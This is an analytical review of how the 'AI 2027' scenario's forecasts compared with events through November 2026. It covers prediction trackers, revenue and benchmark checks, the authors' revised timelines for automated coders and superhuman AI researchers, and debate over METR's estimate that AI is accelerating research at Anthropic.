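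AI learned to hack about a year sooner than in the story, according to *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 the tracker matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to a model that appears in the story in early 2027. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, security flaws unknown to the software's makers, without human help. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for this, and the ability came with general skill in coding and reasoning. The tracker also judged that relations between the US military and the AI companies were developing ahead of the scenario's schedule.

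"AI 2027" has one company staying well ahead of its rivals and pulling away from them again in late 2026. The actual field was nearly level in February 2026, and the company used for the revenue comparison has since changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. One reader of the February grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas. A company with a lead of two months or less would not have the few months that the scenario's slowdown ending requires, unless its rivals slowed down too.

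### Outside assessments

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts and counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

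Todd relied on the authors' own figure of 70 to 90% for the scenario's overall pace, so the ranking is only partly independent of their grading. The revenue comparison is a better check. The forecasters were unusually bullish but still underestimated sales. "AI 2027" puts the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress during 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030. Their errors resembled those in *AI 2027*. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where their median forecast was 88% and the best model reached 81%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.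 Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%, and for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they put at $16 billion and was $30.4 billion. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two other benchmarks, for AI research engineering and mathematics.

The similarity suggests that the scenario's errors were typical of people who expect fast progress, and did not come only from how its authors built the story. But the review wasn't fully independent, because Epoch AI wrote it with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded.

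The tracker is broader than the other assessments. Its author uses AI agents to gather evidence and approves every status change by hand. In April 2026, the author rated 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable, so 27 of 53 were on schedule or better. But the author also wrote that most of the predictions about AI's capabilities were running late, which is hard to reconcile with only four being rated as behind. Some of the late predictions may be among those rated "emerging". The author concluded that the scenario's dangers were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Finding zero-days is itself a capability, though, so it is more accurate to say that some capabilities came early.

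Steve Newman, who writes about AI, objected to the February total. The authors had scored the research speed-up at only 17% of the predicted pace, and Newman considered this the most important part of the forecast. Benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker measures of AI's effect on the world, raised the average.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the 17% came mostly from revising their estimate of the starting point. They had measured progress from their original estimate for April 2025, which they now thought was too high. Similarly, if a child was expected to grow from 100 to 110 centimetres but actually grew from 95 to 102, measuring from 100 would show only 2 of the expected 10 centimetres, even though the child had grown 7. Lifland and Kokotajlo also said that the measure was an educated guess, whereas revenue reflected what AI could do in practice and was ahead of the scenario.

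Their reply explains the low score, but Newman's objection is still a good one. AI research speeds up only as much as AI helps with it, so a lower starting point leaves further to go before a takeoff, even if improvement continues at the predicted rate. The authors acknowledged in August that progress on this measure was behind schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed that judgement in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferring from new METR estimates that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

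## How the authors changed their forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

Through 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland kept moving their forecasts later. In 2026 they moved them earlier three times, and by November they thought 2027 more likely than they had when they published the scenario.

The milestones changed between forecasts, so dates for different milestones can't be compared directly. In December 2025 the authors replaced the superhuman coder with the slightly weaker automated coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on that AI alone than on a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) does nearly every kind of intellectual work at least as well as the leading human experts. The authors treat their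 older forecasts of artificial general intelligence as forecasts of TED-AI.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 |
| Jul 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 |
| Aug 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2029 |
| Nov 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Around 2030 |
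| Nov 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 |
| Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Dec 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 |
| Jan 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | Jan 2035 |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| Apr 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Nov 2027 |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| Aug 2026 | Halstead | AC | Jan 2029 |
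| Aug 2026 | Lifland | AC | Jan 2030 |
| Nov 2026 | All the update's authors | SAR | During 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | All the update's authors | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Before that, the authors' supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but the AI Futures Project admitted that some of the authors had already been assuming there would be none.

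### Later dates in 2025

Until 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's recorded forecasts had only moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date after correcting the timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo had already moved his from 2027 to 2028, and in August he moved it to the end of 2029, around the time of a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

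In November 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His median had moved by about two years. When "AI 2027" was published, his median was 2028, and 2027 was only his single most likely year. The change started a quarrel over the title. Anyone who had taken it as a firm prediction could wrongly conclude that he had given it up after seven months.

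At the end of December the authors replaced the model that titotal had criticised. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still starts from METR's time horizons, but ties them to effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC would need. The model calculates how much effective compute that takes and simulates how soon a company would have it, given its chips, staff and help from AI.

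Once coding is automated, the model tracks the AIs' research taste, their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI becomes an SAR when its taste matches that of the best human researcher. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends largely on whether AIs' taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with Lifland's inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if taste alone improves, and doublings get faster in only 38% of runs.

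The forecast dates for full coding automation moved three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on its superexponential curve and in September 2028 on its exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031. The authors attributed about two years of the larger, five-year gap to expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and counting the chips needed for experiments, which the old model had left out, added about another. New estimates for other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

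Most of the change in the forecasts came from the authors finding faults in their own model, and little came from slow progress in AI. For example, the old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast. It did not account for ideas getting harder to find.

Kokotajlo accepted the later dates partly against his own intuition that the AC was less than five years away. He still expected roughly the scenario's sequence of events, a year or two late. He also wrote down in advance what would change his mind, which makes his later changes easier to judge. He thought a reliable series of measurements of coding uplift would be better evidence than time horizons, and that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would favour earlier dates.

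Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the old *most likely* year with the new model's output for median inputs. Some articles also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site labelled them as results from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. The authors were right about the errors, but they conceded that they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

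### Earlier dates in 2026

In December Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two. He expected companies to reach a limit on how much they could expand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By April no slowdown had appeared. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

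Kokotajlo and colleagues also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close. The median forecasts for AC and TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace.

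By August the authors had found an alternative to time horizons. One trouble with the time-horizon method was that nobody knew what horizon an AC needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Coding uplift has a clearer finishing line. The authors subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x for the AC. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

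log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months. The date depends far more on today's uplift. If that is 4x, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April, the AC arrives around September 2027. If it is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest figure compatible with a METR study, the AC arrives in the spring of 2030.

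The doubling time was also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys had reported an uplift of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy Claude Code users and the second was a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. Mythos Preview was also unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

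The full model gives earlier dates than this sum because it lets uplift grow faster as the AC approaches. Its authors also ran it on time horizons and on revenue, and Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. He tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but the authors acknowledged that they could have been biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo and Lifland still differed widely, with Lifland and colleagues giving 80% ranges for the AC of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

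### METR's report from inside Anthropic

These forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

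METR based the public part of its case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the 1.4 figure would be misleading.

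Outsiders can't settle this from the published report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR's access gives its judgement considerable weight, but the 80% figure is a guess that readers must largely take on trust.

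### The return to 2027

Five days later Lifland and colleagues published forecasts based mainly on METR's estimates, from which they derived an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. Taking 80% of the extra speed in METR's 1.9x (0.9) gives about 0.7, which reproduces their figure. The same calculation gives only 1.3x if it starts from the 1.4x for all developers.

An acceleration of 1.7x is five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches that speed around April 2027, soon after its leading company gets superhuman coders. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast among the authors, gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. There had been some warning, though. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about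 six weeks before he wrote, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Reality went from well behind the scenario on this measure to ahead of it when the authors changed how they estimated AI's contribution. In February and August they had used surveys, trials and their own judgement of how much AI helped researchers. In November they worked backwards from how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including models the public had not seen. AI's contribution had probably grown since August, but it need not have jumped. If METR is right, the August estimate was already too low when the authors made it.

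The authors then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about AI's effect on their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
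| Apply a simple takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The February date is the least reliable because it comes from the few runs that happened to fit, in a model that had just failed an important test. The date moved later when the authors also required the runs to show a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The other methods are simpler, and most point to 2027, but several rely on the same signs of acceleration at Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmations.

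### Whether AI is the cause

Everything after the 1.7x depends on whether AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra worked out how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to have done so. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter about equally, research work has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10x.

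If coding uplift were already 10x, the remainder in the August calculation would have to grow only from 9 to 19, about one doubling, and the AC would be five or six months away. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12x in October.

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then changed position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the 12x figure came from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji. Even 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep current models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this means working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

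The OpenAI answers are a useful check on the polls, but they understate AI's total effect because they compare new models with an older one rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also thinks the true effect is larger than the answers suggest, though not by much. Lifland and colleagues had warned that staff reports might be too optimistic.

Tadepalli also argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's 1.9x by that leaves about 1.5x for AI and everything else, which would still be a large acceleration. The gain from experiment compute would not keep compounding as gains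 from better AI might, because a company can shift only so many chips to experiments.

Tadepalli sees Google's return to the front of the field as further evidence that help from internal models is not currently decisive. If it were, Google should have fallen further behind, because its published results on research automation look less dramatic than Anthropic's. Tadepalli grants that Google's internal models may still be weaker than its rivals'.

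In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that AI research is accelerating but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks most of the new evidence should have been visible months earlier, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

An SAR only has to be superhuman at AI research, while a TED-AI must match top experts in nearly every field. In the authors' model, a TED-AI follows fairly directly from an SAR, because AIs that do research well can build more general successors. People who expect a longer wait often answer that these systems would still need data from other kinds of work, where good results are harder to define and slower to collect. METR studied tasks with clear specifications at an AI company, so its report gives little reason to prefer either view. The authors' 35 to 65% forecast for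 TED-AI before 2028 therefore depends much more on their model of takeoff than their SAR forecast does.
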